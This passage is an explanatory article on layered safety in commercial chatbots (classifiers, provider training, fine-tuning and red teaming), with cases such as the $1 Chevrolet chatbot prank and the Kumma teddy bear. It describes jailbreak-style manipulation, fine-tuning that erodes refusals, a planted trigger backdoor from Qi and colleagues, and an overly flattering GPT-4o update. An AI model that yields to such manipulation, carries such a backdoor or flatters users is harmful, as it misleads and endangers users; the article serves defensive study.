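# Layered safety in commercial chatbots: general-purpose models, tailored models and red teaming

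## What a layered chatbot deployment is made of

A commercial chatbot is a program on a website or in an app that answers customers in ordinary language. Many companies that run one pay for access to a general-purpose AI model, which its maker offers to the public for any use, instead of training their own. They add safeguards because a model that can write about nearly anything can also write something that hurts a customer or costs the company money.

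A layered chatbot deployment often combines a general-purpose model, tailored models and red teaming. The general-purpose model is used much as its maker sells it, with whatever safety training the maker gave it. Tailored models are trained or fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of chosen examples) for one product, audience or task. They may answer customers or only check the chatbot's inputs and outputs. In red teaming, people, sometimes with the help of software, try to make the chatbot fail so that the company can fix it.

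A provider is a company that trains a model and offers it to others, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A deployer builds a chatbot on such a model and offers it to users, the people who type the messages. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* notes that these roles often blur, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for safety. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines these roles a little differently. Under the Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority outside private life, while a company that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider". A shop that builds a chatbot and then runs it would probably be both a downstream provider and a deployer.

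### The path of a message

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website that runs on a general-purpose model from an outside provider. The chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages a day, nearly all about matters such as opening hours, repeat prescriptions and side effects. In the other 0.1%, or 1,000 messages a day, users seek something harmful, such as a way to get a controlled drug without a prescription. A parent then asks the chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous for a two-year-old.

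Before the parent typed anything, the chain's developers had written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation. These might include instructions to discuss only medicines and the chain's services, refer emergencies to a poison helpline and quote no prices. A system prompt costs little and takes minutes to change. However, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that a prompt can request a behaviour but cannot guarantee it, and singles out hostile and ambiguous messages as the cases where this matters.

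The parent's message then goes to an input check, usually a safety classifier, which is a separate model that labels text as allowed or not. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*, part of the manual for the models Microsoft sells through its cloud service, describes classifiers that scan messages for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and for attempts to subvert the model. The deployer sets a threshold for each of the four content categories. The low setting flags even mild material, and the high setting flags only the most severe. A flag can be recorded without further action, or it can block the message. If the message is blocked, the deployer's software receives an error that names the category, according to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*. A strict self-harm filter could well flag a question about a dangerous dose, even though this parent has an urgent and legitimate reason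 to ask.

If the message passes, the answering model receives it together with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and often some reference text, here perhaps the paracetamol leaflet. The model has had safety training and may refuse. Microsoft's *Harms mitigation strategies with Azure AI* advises most deployers against relying on that training alone, because language models make mistakes and attackers can get round the training. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells the additional check it recommends. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a non-commercial review of the research, reaches much the same conclusion. Its example combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and monitoring.

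An output check scans the draft answer before the parent sees it. It can catch problems that a check on the question misses, because an innocent question can produce a bad answer, and a disguised request may look harmful only once it has been answered. An output check can also look for faults other than harmful content. Microsoft offers controls, some still in preview, for personal data and for answers that stray from the reference text. If the chatbot is an agent, meaning that it can also take actions such as reordering a prescription, Microsoft's system can also scan the instruction sent to other software and the data that comes back. However, an agent's own set of controls completely replaces the set on its underlying model, so strict settings on the model don't protect an agent with lax ones.

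The answer now appears on the parent's screen, and a copy goes into a log. Staff can read flagged conversations, look for patterns and shut the chatbot down if necessary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) add in *International AI Safety Report* that logs and incident reports build up data on how often and how things go wrong. This review usually comes too late to help the person who received the bad answer, but it can help later users.

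Every check on this path takes time and computing power, and Ramnauth and colleagues warn that heavy layering can slow the conversation and irritate users. This is one reason deployers limit how many checks they add.

The general-purpose model usually sits in the middle of the path and writes the answer. A tailored model can replace it, or work as a classifier before or after it. Much of this comes ready-made. Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* counts four layers in most finished applications, and treats the model and the safety system as parts of a platform that many applications share. The system prompt, reference text and screen design depend on the product. The pharmacy chain can therefore rent a violence filter but has to write its own rules about medicines.

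Red teaming tests the whole path that a customer's message takes, but is not a step on it. Testers pose as hostile or careless users, send messages down the path and record the output. In *AI Safety Part I*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Alex Stamos (2026) puts red teaming before release, as a separate stage from the safeguards that run during conversations and the monitoring that follows. A loop leads from monitoring back to the earlier stages. This loop matters because a discovered fault remains until somebody rewrites the prompt, retrains a model or changes a threshold.

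### Layers and tiers

People who describe such systems also use the words "tiered" and "consumer-grade". Neither has an agreed technical definition, and neither is among the 68 terms that the AI Act defines. "Consumer-grade AI" is most usefully read as a general-purpose model that the deployer takes without retraining. "Tier" is more confusing because it already has other meanings, unrelated to the route that a message takes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "risk tiers" are levels of dangerous capability at which an AI company promises stronger precautions. In Stamos's slides, they are the AI Act's classes of use, from banned to minimal risk.

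Every message to a chatbot passes through all of its layers, while tiers are alternatives used for different requests or users. If each message to the pharmacy passes through an input check, the answering model and an output check, the chatbot has three layers and no tiers. If the chain also sends dosage questions to a model tailored to medicine and questions about opening hours to a cheap general-purpose one, or gives its own pharmacists a looser filter than the public, the chatbot has tiers as well. Microsoft applies tiers to its business customers by letting only those it has approved turn off the content filters. A fallback is another kind of tier, in which a flagged request goes to a different and usually less capable model instead of being refused, as happens with some requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

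An extra layer gives the system one more chance to stop each harmful message. An extra tier concentrates the expensive safeguards where the deployer expects harmful messages, but doesn't by itself add another chance to stop them. Tiers therefore depend on correct sorting, because a harmful message in the wrong tier is handled with weaker safeguards.

### Two early failures

In December 2023 Chris White, a software engineer in California, noticed that the chatbot on a Watsonville Chevrolet dealer's site ran on ChatGPT. He asked it for a computer program, and it wrote one. After he posted screenshots, other people joined in, and one got the chatbot to accept an offer of one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, which had a list price starting at $58,195, according to VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1*. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) pointed out that the deal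 was not legally binding. The chatbot's vendor, the software company Fullpath, quickly removed it from that dealer's site.

In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz (2023), counted 3,000 attempts to get silly answers and reported that 99% of them failed, which leaves about 30 that worked. The count is the vendor's own and is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, where it described the 3,000 as attempts to hack the chat and said all of them failed. Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. Fullpath's statement also described the product as a limited version of ChatGPT for car shoppers. The limits evidently held most of the time, but no further layer caught the answers that got through.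 A crude output check that blocked any promise to sell at a stated price would have helped, but a filter for hate and violence would not, because the answers contained neither. Fullpath's own remedy was an update that identifies and bans such users, so the pranksters in effect did some unpaid red teaming.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to a sincere question. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's page linked in the reply ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada would not pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Christopher Rivers (2024) of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded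 C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

The ruling is poor evidence of an early AI failure, though commentators often cite it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* observes that the decision leaves open whether it used AI. The conversation also took place some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ruling does show that one small-claims tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. It also shows a kind of fault that no input check can catch, because there was nothing wrong with the question. Only a comparison of the answer with the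 airline's actual policy would have caught it.

Different faults call for different safeguards, and each safeguard sometimes fails. Engineers in other dangerous industries have long dealt with this by putting several protections in a row, a practice known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it with the standard comparison to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

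### Counting failures

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial tests in which the system produces output it should not. If a red team makes 200 attempts and 6 work, the rate is 3%. The rate means little without the number of tries, because repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one will work. On Horwitz's figures, the car dealer's chatbot had a rate of about 1%, but people tried many times. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt is independent. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who used prompt injection (inputs written to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries, based on rates that AI developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. With independent tries, that would be only about 7% per attempt.

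A single safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. A classifier that reads 50 harmful messages and passes 5 has a miss rate of 10%. A false positive is a harmless message or answer that the safeguard blocks or reroutes. If the classifier reads 1,000 harmless messages and blocks 10, its false positive rate is 1%. For a given classifier, a stricter threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones, such as questions from worried parents.

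If the pharmacy chain's input check had these rates, it would stop 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages sent each day and let 100 through. It would also block 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About eleven of every twelve blocked messages would be harmless, even though the check correctly passes 99% of harmless messages, because there are so many more of them than harmful ones.

Suppose the chain adds a second check with the same error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, 10 harmful messages a day get past both, and the number of innocent messages blocked rises to nearly 20,000. But independence is a large assumption. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* is largely about safeguards that fail together, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks built to defeat each layer in turn got through several layers. If the two checks learned from the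 same examples and have the same blind spot, the second could pass all 100 harmful messages that the first missed.

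## The general-purpose model as the base layer

The pharmacy chain's answering model comes with protections that the chain did not build. The provider trained the model to handle dangerous requests safely, monitors its service for misuse, and sets rules that every deployer must accept. These protections are the base layer of a chatbot, and some deployers add little else.

### How safety training works

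A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. This stage doesn't teach it to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Providers then train it further, usually in two steps. First, people write or select example conversations with good answers, including refusals, and the model learns to imitate them. Second, the model produces several answers to the same message, and human raters, or another model that applies written rules, choose the best one. Many providers train a second model to predict those choices as a score, and adjust the main model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers.

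The training teaches the model when to answer as well as when to refuse. Someone who asks what cocaine is can get a short factual answer with a warning, while someone who asks how to make it should get a refusal. The provider decides which requests to refuse, and for most general-purpose models it assumes the user is an adult. A toy company that pays to use the model gets limits meant for adults unless it adds stricter ones.

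Safety training makes bad answers less likely but cannot rule them out. Most chatbots also generate text with some randomness, so they may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) noticed this when they tested talking toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. Fine-tuning by the deployer can also weaken a model's refusals.

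### What the provider's own app adds

In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI controls the account and the interface as well as the model, so it can ask for the user's age, offer a different service to teenagers (as with ChatGPT for Teens), show a helpline number and give parents some control. In a statement to Axios' *Study* (2026), Anthropic described classifiers that recognise signs of crisis and bring up support in real time.

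Most deployers reach the model through a programming interface, or API, which lets their app send text to the model and receive text back. The model's safety training still shapes its answers, which may well mention a helpline. But account settings and on-screen messages are part of the app, so the deployer has to build them. The provider often can't help much, because it doesn't know whether the user is a child or an adult.

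OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it gives deployers using its API some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for policy violations. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy companies are required to use these tools or whether any do.

### The Kumma teddy bear

In November 2025, a $99 teddy bear made the gap between app and API very visible. Kumma, made by the Singapore company FoloToy, has a speaker inside, and a child talks to it by holding down a button in its paw. By default it used GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, though owners could choose another model on a website.

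Murray and colleagues bought Kumma and three other AI toys, one of which could not hold an internet connection long enough to test. The other two were Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. The researchers asked each toy where to find dangerous household objects, raised mature subjects such as sex and drugs, and told it they had to leave. They asked about inappropriate topics both at the start of a conversation and during longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Experts in developmental psychology endorsed the approach, but the testers were all adults. The report describes a sample of answers and does not count attempts, so readers cannot calculate an attack success rate from it.

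Kumma failed in several ways. On its default setting, it told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It sometimes added that a child should ask an adult, but that does little good once the child knows where the items are. When a tester brought up drugs or sex early in a conversation, the bear tended to give some information and then change the subject.

The long conversations went much worse. After a tester introduced one sexual topic, the bear's answers became more explicit and brought in new sexual themes, including role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children. In the most graphic exchange the tester asked persistently, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to do the same. Still, much of the escalation came from the bear, so a child could have set it off without any skill at getting round safeguards, just by using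 the wrong word and talking for long enough.

The most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from a different model, Mistral Large, which the testers had selected on FoloToy's website. News reports often leave this out and list the match instructions among the reasons for OpenAI's response. OpenAI did not train that model and could not have fixed it. FoloToy let owners switch models, which also meant switching to different safety training.

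The other two toys did better. Curio's rocket refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Its privacy policy names OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so it may well use an OpenAI model too. Miko 3 usually remembered nothing from one prompt to the next, so its conversations had little chance to drift. Both toys failed occasionally, and Miko 3 told a user whose age was set to five where matches were likely to be found. If the three toys used similar models, most of the difference came from what their makers had added, but Curio and Miko disclose too little about their models for anyone to be sure.

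The table sets what PIRG found in Kumma beside the division of work between provider and deployer.

| Protection | In the provider's own app | In a product that uses the API | Kumma in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Provider | Provider | Depended on the model the owner chose |
| Monitoring for misuse | Provider | Provider, which can suspend the deployer | OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report |
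| Age setting | Provider | Deployer | None |
| Parental consent | Provider | Deployer | None before first use |
| Reports to parents | Provider | Deployer | None, despite a claim on FoloToy's website |
| Time limits | Provider | Deployer | None |

PIRG published its findings on 13 November. Within a week OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported, and FoloToy had stopped selling its AI toys. The suspension shows the strength and limits of a provider's monitoring. OpenAI could cut off the whole product at once, which no filter inside the bear could do, but it acted only after outsiders had bought the bear and published what they heard.

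The toys went back on sale about a week later. In a 25 November statement quoted in Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*, FoloToy said it had spent a full week on review and testing and had upgraded its content moderation and child-safety systems. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Futurism that a week seemed "on the short side".

Reports differ on which model the bear then used. Must Share News reported that FoloToy named Coze, a chatbot service from the Chinese company ByteDance, on its website. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 on the list of models owners could choose, and concluded that the suspension seemed to be over. Both reports could be right, since the bear had always offered a choice of models.

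PIRG tested Kumma again, and by December the bear no longer explained how to light a match or talked about sexual kinks, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. This is real progress on the faults PIRG had publicised, but it is weaker evidence about faults nobody had yet looked for. The retest also doesn't show which layer made the difference, because FoloToy seems to have changed the model and its own filters in the same week.

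### Provider rules and the toys on sale

OpenAI's usage policies require deployers to keep minors safe and not expose them to sexual or violent content. ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that no one under 13 may use any of its services. But an OpenAI representative told Ars Technica that companies whose products target children must get parental consent and follow the relevant laws, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects a child's data.

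Six-year-olds are not allowed to use ChatGPT, but a company can apparently put the model behind it into a toy bear for them if it meets certain conditions. Murray and colleagues ask why OpenAI allows this when it has no chatbot of its own for that age group. One possible answer is that a careful toy maker could restrict the model until it is suitable. Kumma was not such a product. Its testers could start talking to it before anyone had given consent, so it seems to have failed even the condition that OpenAI could most easily have checked.

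PIRG looked at AI toys again in March 2026 and found more than two dozen whose sellers advertised them as powered by leading AI models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. These advertisements don't prove which model is inside, since a seller might well borrow a famous name, and a provider can't enforce its rules on a deployer it can't identify. The previous December, when OpenAI was investigating the toy company Alilo, it told Ars Technica that it was checking whether Alilo was using its API at all.

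PIRG also tried to sign up as a developer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, Futurism reported. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes each time. The exercise shows that a new deployer can build a working product quickly and with little screening, though not how long the product would last once it had many users and the provider's monitoring could detect problems.

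Toy makers' own safeguards vary too. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media for families, found that 27% of the answers from the AI toys it tested were unsuitable for children, although every toy had safeguards for sensitive topics. That figure depends on the testers' questions, and ordinary play might produce a much lower one. Even so, 27% is high for children's products.

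### What newer models do better

Deployers have good reason to rely on the provider's safety work. A provider can spread the cost of safety research over all its customers, and it sees far more conversations than almost any deployer. A toy start-up has neither the staff nor the data to learn how people in a mental health crisis talk to chatbots, but it can pay to use a model from a company that has both.

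Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran the broadest recent test of the results. It simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, Axios reported in August 2026. The test covered dozens of models and measured 14 kinds of behaviour related to mental health. To make the simulated users realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic searched real chats for patterns and shared these in anonymised form, but not the chats themselves. Two of the companies being tested therefore supplied material for the test, though it's hard to see where else Transluce could have got it.

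Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide outright or reinforce delusions. Most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Answers also increasingly mixed helpful and harmful material. A model might urge the user to seek support and then supply what the user had asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which more often supplied it without such advice, but it can mislead a deployer who checks only whether an answer to a distressed user includes a helpline. Kumma's answer about the knives was a cruder example of harmful material combined with safety advice, in this case to ask an adult.

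Two smaller tests found a similar pattern. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role-plays about suicide and ran them on six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as teenagers might use them. Their responses to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm had improved significantly, but they kept missing warning signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders and psychosis. Common Sense Media attributes this to the companies' focus on suicide prevention.

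That explanation suggests that newer models improve most where providers have worked hardest. Providers have had strong reasons to work on how their models respond to suicide, including lawsuits from bereaved families. Far fewer people have pressed them about what a teddy bear should tell a five-year-old, so a toy company can't assume that newer models have improved as much for its own use.

The choice of provider also matters. According to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, Chinese models did worse overall in Transluce's tests, reinforcing delusions more often and suggesting help from real people less often. A deployer who moves to a cheaper model, or to a new provider after a suspension, may lose protection that its customers were unaware of.

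### Long conversations

Kumma's worst answers came late in conversations. OpenAI had described the same weakness three months earlier, in a statement that Murray and colleagues quote, saying that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The weakness also affects OpenAI's own app, ChatGPT. Murray and colleagues see it in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI.

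Long conversations probably go wrong more often for two reasons. They give the model more chances to fail, much as repeated attempts help an attacker. If 1% of answers are bad, independently of one another, about 45% of sixty-answer conversations will contain at least one. The rate of bad answers also seems to rise as a conversation goes on. The model produces each answer from the whole conversation so far, and after an hour the system prompt is a small part of a large text. If earlier answers have moved towards a forbidden subject, the next one is only a small step further.

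MindEval, a test in which chatbots act as therapists for simulated patients, provides some evidence that quality falls in longer conversations. RicardoRei (2025), head of AI research at Sword Health and one of MindEval's designers, reported that 12 leading models did worse in 40-turn conversations than in 20-turn ones. The result supports OpenAI's admission only indirectly, because MindEval scores the quality of therapy, and safety is only one part of that.

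Many tests are too short to catch the problem. Mpathic's role-plays ran for 10 to 15 turns, and a child can easily talk to a toy for longer. The simplest remedy is to limit the length of conversations, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot in 2023, or to limit how much the chatbot remembers. Miko 3's poor memory had a similar effect, but Murray and colleagues point out that it also made the toy duller, which is presumably why some toy makers don't limit memory this way.

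### Updates from the provider

A deployer that rents a model doesn't control when the model changes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI had not intended this and did not catch it before release. A small deployer does less testing, so it would be less likely to notice a similar change in its own product.

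Providers usually let deployers stay on a fixed version of a model, which keeps its behaviour steady until the provider retires that version and the deployer has to move. If newer models are safer on the whole, staying on an old version also leaves the product less safe than it could be. Kumma was still using GPT-4o by default in November 2025, three months after OpenAI had released GPT-5.

Even a better model can make the layers around it work less well. Suppose the pharmacy chain has tuned its output check to a model that refuses most questions about overdoses. A new version might answer more of them carefully and correctly, as the parent with the paracetamol question needs. The old check might then block those answers, and the chain wouldn't know unless it ran its tests again.

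## Tailored models that answer the user

A deployer that wants answers different from the general-purpose model's can write a system prompt, fine-tune the model or train its own. Each successive option gives the deployer more control and more of the safety work that the provider would otherwise do.

### Three degrees of tailoring

The pharmacy chain's system prompt may be only a page long. It leaves the model unchanged, and deleting the prompt removes the tailoring. The model must process the prompt again with every message, so a long prompt makes each answer slightly slower and more expensive. The software may also retrieve relevant reference text, such as the paracetamol leaflet, and give it to the model to write from. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

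Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The chain might collect a few thousand conversations in which its pharmacists answered customers well. Each training example has a system prompt *s*, a customer's message *u* and the desired answer *a*. Starting from the provider's parameters θ, the training looks for a change Δθ that makes the desired answers as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises this sum over all the examples:

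Σ −log *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ)

The resulting model answers more like the pharmacists, even with a short prompt. The computing can be very cheap. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) paid less than $0.20 to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples. Most of the cost comes from finding good examples and testing the result, and the deployer has to repeat much of this work when the provider retires the original model.

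A deployer that trains its own model chooses all the training text and inherits no safety training. This takes far more data, computing power and specialist staff than adapting an existing model, so few deployers do it. Slingshot AI says it trained its own model for Ash, its mental-health chatbot. It trained the model on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, then fine-tuned it on experts' annotations.

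| | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Instructions, often with reference text | Example conversations with the desired answers | A large body of text, then examples and ratings |
| What changes | Only the text the model reads | The provider's parameters, usually slightly | Everything |
| Main cost | Extra text to process with every message | Good examples, and new tests after each round | Data, computing power and staff |
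| Provider's safety training | Stays in place | May weaken | Absent, so the deployer must supply its own |

Companies' own labels can make it unclear whether they trained a model or fine-tuned an existing one. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes the case of Nomi, an app whose chatbots play a friend or romantic partner. Nomi told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that it had a proprietary model but did no initial training, so the model presumably began as someone else's.

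### Why Slack left its models unmodified

The workplace messaging company Slack used off-the-shelf models for Slack AI, which summarises conversations and answers search questions, even though the company had an enormous supply of text to fine-tune on. Slack had promised customers that data would not leak from one company's workspace to another's, and concluded that it could not guarantee this if it trained a model on their messages. A fine-tuned model has one set of parameters for everyone, and language models sometimes repeat pieces of their training text, so a phrase from one firm's private channel might turn up in another firm's summary.

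Slack's software adds the relevant messages to each request, but only those the user is already allowed to read. The model doesn't retain them. Slack also runs the model inside its own section of Amazon's cloud, so the model's maker never receives the messages. Adding messages to each request limits Slack to models that accept very long inputs, and longer inputs slow down the answers.

The pharmacy chain has at least as strong a reason as Slack to leave the model unmodified, since its customers' messages contain medical details. Slack did so for privacy, but this also preserves the provider's safety training.

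### How harmless examples can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning rewards the model only for matching the example answers. If the pharmacists' conversations are all about opening hours and side effects, none of the answers is a refusal, and nothing in the training penalizes a change that makes refusals less likely. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why safety declines. The model may lose some of its safety training as its parameters change, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Or many examples of the model doing as asked may upset the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

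Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and gave them to each model before and after fine-tuning, using the same system prompt both times. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

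One pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset instead raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Deliberately harmful examples caused larger increases, and ten of them were enough to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But an honest deployer could cause the smaller increases by accident. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than most, so a deployer that retests only for violence and self-harm could miss much of the damage.

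Qi and colleagues then mixed harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the Alpaca data. With 250 of these safety examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after tuning was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. The examples reduced harmful answers by about a third, but the rate was still roughly four times as high as before tuning. One likely reason is that the added examples taught refusal only by imitation, while the original safety training had also used people's ratings of the model's answers.

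They also recommend retesting a tuned model on a wide range of harmful requests and holding it back if it fails. Retesting should catch most accidental damage, but it is weaker against sabotage. Qi and colleagues built a model with a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when the requests contained a trigger they had planted. This matters to deployers who use models that strangers have fine-tuned and shared online. Character.AI, the most popular companion app among Australian children, told eSafety that about 15% of its models were of this kind. All of the models at Chub AI, a smaller companion service, were of this kind, and the company ran no checks on their output.

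Both models in the 2023 experiments are long out of date, so the percentages don't measure how much less often a current model would refuse after fine-tuning. But the basic cause remains wherever a deployer fine-tunes on examples that contain no refusals. Filtering out harmful examples doesn't remove this cause, because the text that weakened refusals in 2023 was harmless. This limit applies to Chai, Character.AI and Nomi, which all fine-tune on their users' conversations and all told eSafety that they screen for at least some harmful material.

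A more recent result suggests that a heavily tuned model can still refuse reliably if its training includes refusal. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash on a standard set of plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Ash gave safe answers in 99.95% of 2,000 runs, compared with 100% for three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. However, the researchers didn't test Ash's model before its fine-tuning, so the result can't show whether the tuning made it less safe. To find that out about its own model, a deployer has to run the same tests before and after tuning.

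### Companions and general assistants

Slingshot AI tuned Ash to recognise risk, whereas companion apps tailor their chatbots mainly to be good company. A comparison published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025 suggests that this focus can affect safety. Ryan Brewster of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and his colleagues tested 25 consumer chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. They analysed 75 conversations in which a simulated teenager described a crisis such as suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault.

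According to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, the companions did worse on all five of the researchers' measures: appropriateness, understandability, referral to help, recognizing when a case needed a human professional, and empathy. The empathy result is striking because emotional closeness is much of what companion apps sell. One chatbot told the simulated assault victim that "your actions may have attracted unwanted attention". All the general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, but only 46.7% of the companions did, according to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025).

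The gap may exist because a companion has to stay in character and keep the conversation going, and sending the user to a helpline interrupts both. Chai's answer to eSafety shows how a product's purpose can shape its safeguards. The company deliberately does not monitor the emotional tone of conversations, because it considers this technically inappropriate for storytelling, and tries to classify the user's intent instead.

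But the products compared differ in much more than tailoring. Companion companies are often small, with few safety staff, and may use cheaper models. Some of their chatbots may not run on tailored models in the stricter sense. About two-thirds of the models behind Nomi were unmodified commercial ones, so at least some of its tailoring probably came from prompts. Three conversations per chatbot are also too few to rank individual products.

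The general assistants also fell short, failing to refer the teenager to a helpline or similar resource in about 25% of conversations. Common Sense Media tested four leading assistants over thousands of messages, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. It reported that the chatbots missed warning signs, and that they often got sidetracked by minor details or offered medical explanations for a psychiatric emergency. An editorial published with Brewster's letter concluded that current systems are nowhere near ready for teenagers to use safely, according to Scimex's *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis*.

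### Character.AI's model for under-18s

In October 2024, a mother sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her teenage son. Two months later, amid a second lawsuit, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, Axios reported in *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). The company said it aimed to steer the model away from sensitive or suggestive answers.

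Character.AI later told eSafety that all but one of its other proprietary models had used the same training data as the teen model. Most of the difference must therefore have come from later training and from the safeguards around the model. The company reported extensive further training in safe behaviour, classifiers that blocked more material and a narrower choice of characters. It also gave parents some controls and notified under-18s after an hour on the service.

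These changes probably made the answers tamer, but neither account compares harmful answers from the teen and adult models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The teen model protected only users Character.AI identified as under 18. The company had no robust age check until at least September 2025, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 could presumably get the adult model.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that under-18s would no longer be able to have open-ended chats with its characters. According to eSafety, the change took effect on 25 November, although the regulator's later report puts the end of teen chat in Australia in early 2026. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company referred to questions about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology", but did not say that its teen model had failed. Improving the answers to individual messages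 does not settle whether a 14-year-old should spend hours a day with an artificial friend. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) objected that even the ban did not address the underlying problem, because adults still had the features that encourage emotional dependence.

A company that wants to train a safe companion for teenagers also has to decide what "safe" means, and parents and experts disagree about that. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and experts in developmental psychology excerpts from young people's real Character.AI conversations. Across 26 interviews, parents tended to see high risk in a single mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. Training on the parents' judgements would produce a model that interrupts often.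 The experts' approach requires a system that follows a user over many conversations, which fine-tuning on single answers cannot provide.

### Chai's refusal model

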